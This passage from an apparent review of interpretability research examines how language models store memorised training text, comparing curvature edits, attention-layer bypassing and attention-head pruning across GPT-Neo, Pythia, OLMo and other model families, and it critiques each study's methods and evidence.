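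Bernstein and colleagues found that the choice of sample can determine whether the method works. They trained image classifiers with 10 per cent wrong labels and calculated the Fisher information exactly within each layer. When they used only correctly labelled images for this calculation, the high-curvature directions across the network mostly served the real task. When they included the mislabelled images, this separation no longer held across the whole network, although it remained in some layers. Similarly, if the sample used to calculate curvature contains a lot of memorised text, the edit might fail to remove that text.

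They also trained small transformers on regression problems, each defined by a hidden rule that the model had to infer from examples in the prompt. The models eventually memorised the rules that recurred in training and became worse at new ones. Keeping only the high-curvature directions in one MLP layer reversed about half of this decline but worsened performance on the memorised rules. The same edit to the attention layer worsened performance on both new and memorised rules. The memorised rules had recurred many times in training, yet they were still in low-curvature directions. But a rule produces different examples each time, so it is closer to a repeated fact than to a repeated passage.

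### Bypassing attention layer by layer

The curvature edit to OLMo changed only MLP layers, whereas Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, changed only attention. They made every token in a layer attend only to itself, which stops the layer from moving information between positions. They chose this method because the layer still produces an output, while setting its attention to zero made the models generate gibberish. They edited one layer at a time in two GPT-Neo and four Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters.

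Bypassing an early layer stopped nearly all recitation but severely damaged the model. Bypassing a layer in the last quarter of the model often reduced recitation substantially with little effect on benchmark scores, though the reduction was smaller in larger models. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the later layers is mainly responsible for memorisation, which fits the late-layer attention patterns that Dentan and colleagues reported for recalled text.

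Menta and colleagues' own results with groups of layers suggest instead that recitation depends on attention throughout the network. Bypassing all the attention layers in any quarter of the network brought exact recitation close to zero. The last quarter differs mainly in that other abilities depend little on its attention layers. They did not bypass any MLP layers, so they cannot compare the two kinds of layer.

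The benchmarks may also miss some of the damage. In PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the model only has to choose the better of two answers, so a disturbance too small to change its choice could still stop it from reciting a text exactly. Scores fell further on the tests of language understanding, including LAMBADA, where the model must produce the exact last word of a passage.

Menta and colleagues support their conclusion with a proof that an early bypass can cause larger changes, because later layers may amplify them. The proof compares upper limits on the changes, which need not match their actual sizes. It also applies to all text, so it doesn't explain why late attention would matter especially for recitation.

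### Pruning heads that ordinary text can spare

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* selects individual heads instead of whole layers. The researchers gave each head an on–off switch and, with the model's weights fixed, trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss. They trained the switches once on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103 and once on passages from LAMBADA, using no memorised sequences in either case. They also removed the same number of heads at random, averaging the results over five attempts. The table gives the reduction in 32-extractable sequences, calculated from the published counts.

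| Model | Text used to choose heads | Heads removed | Reduction, chosen heads | Reduction, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | WikiText | 729 of 1,200 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | LAMBADA | 558 of 1,200 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | WikiText | 396 of 1,024 | 85.6% | 78.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | LAMBADA | 249 of 1,024 | 65.0% | 63.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | WikiText | 374 of 1,024 | 82.5% | 76.2% |
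| Pythia 6.9B | LAMBADA | 244 of 1,024 | 63.9% | 62.5% |

(The published counts for random pruning in GPT-2 XL are identical in both settings, although the number of heads differs, so one set is probably a mistake.)

The choice of heads greatly affected how well the models predicted ordinary text. In GPT-2 XL, removing the chosen heads lowered perplexity on WikiText from 10.1 to 9.2, while removing random heads raised it to 146.8. The choice had much less effect on recitation of memorised text, which in the Pythia models depended mainly on how many heads were removed.

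The two kinds of ordinary text led to different sets of heads being removed, and removing either set reduced recitation. If only a handful of heads were responsible for recitation, removing a set that did not include them should have left it intact. The researchers therefore conclude that memorisation is distributed across the attention heads.

This is reasonable but not conclusive, because different sets can still share many heads. In GPT-2 XL, the two sets must share at least 87 heads, and two random sets of these sizes would share about 339. The researchers do not report the actual overlap. The random removals also do not rule out a few essential heads. If recitation in Pythia 2.8B needed three particular heads, removing 249 at random would hit at least one of them 57 per cent of the time, which is not far from the average reduction of 63.4 per cent. But each attempt would then stop either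 nearly all recitation or hardly any, so the individual results of the five attempts could settle the question.

In Pythia 2.8B, attention heads put more than 95 per cent of their attention on a single token 40 per cent more often for memorised text than for other text. The model's predictions were also much more confident for memorised text. The gap between its two highest token scores averaged 8.79 for memorised text and 2.01 for other text, which correspond to odds of about 6,600 to 1 and 7 to 1 for the top token over the second. Pruning lowered these gaps to 3.60 and 1.86. The researchers propose that many heads focus on the same tokens and jointly push the model towards the memorised continuation, and that pruning weakens this push.

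The paper describes this evidence as correlational. After pruning, attention became less sharp and the model less certain, but neither change necessarily caused the other. The paper also does not compare memorised text with equally predictable text that was not memorised, which might produce the same sharp attention. The method leaves the remaining weights unchanged, and the paper warns that longer prompts or other ways of sampling may still recover the text.

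### What recurs across model families

GPT-Neo and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, so findings from these two families may not apply to others. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* covers 20 models from six families: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder (trained on code) and three generations of OLMo.

A recurring finding is that memorised text is more sensitive to disturbance. The researchers added random noise to the residual stream after the first layer. Attention in the later layers moved back towards that of the undisturbed model, but less so for memorised text. They take this as a sign that specific components handle memorisation. It could equally mean that almost any damage to a model harms recitation first, which would explain part of the effect of pruning heads or bypassing layers.

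In each family, the probability of the correct token also rises sharply in the later layers. This happens for both memorised and unmemorised text, so the researchers regard it as a general part of producing output. Attention in these layers may therefore help to output recited text without storing it.

Their head ablations gave more mixed results. For each sequence, they listed the 20 per cent of heads whose removal changed the recitation most. Within one type of text, such as legal documents or code, the lists for different sequences had an average Jaccard index of 58 to 97 per cent. Between types of text, it was 14 to 52 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for random lists. In Pythia 12B, the average between types was only 15 per cent, and no head was important for every type. The two larger StarCoder models also had no head that was important for every type.

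The layers that contain the important heads also differ between model families. In Pythia, heads become less important with depth, while OLMo 2 13B has another group of important heads in its middle and later layers. Models within a family have similar profiles whatever their size, and the three OLMo generations resemble each other. The researchers attribute this to each family's training recipe. If they are right, a map of Pythia's recitation heads cannot be used for another family, even for the same text with the same number of copies.
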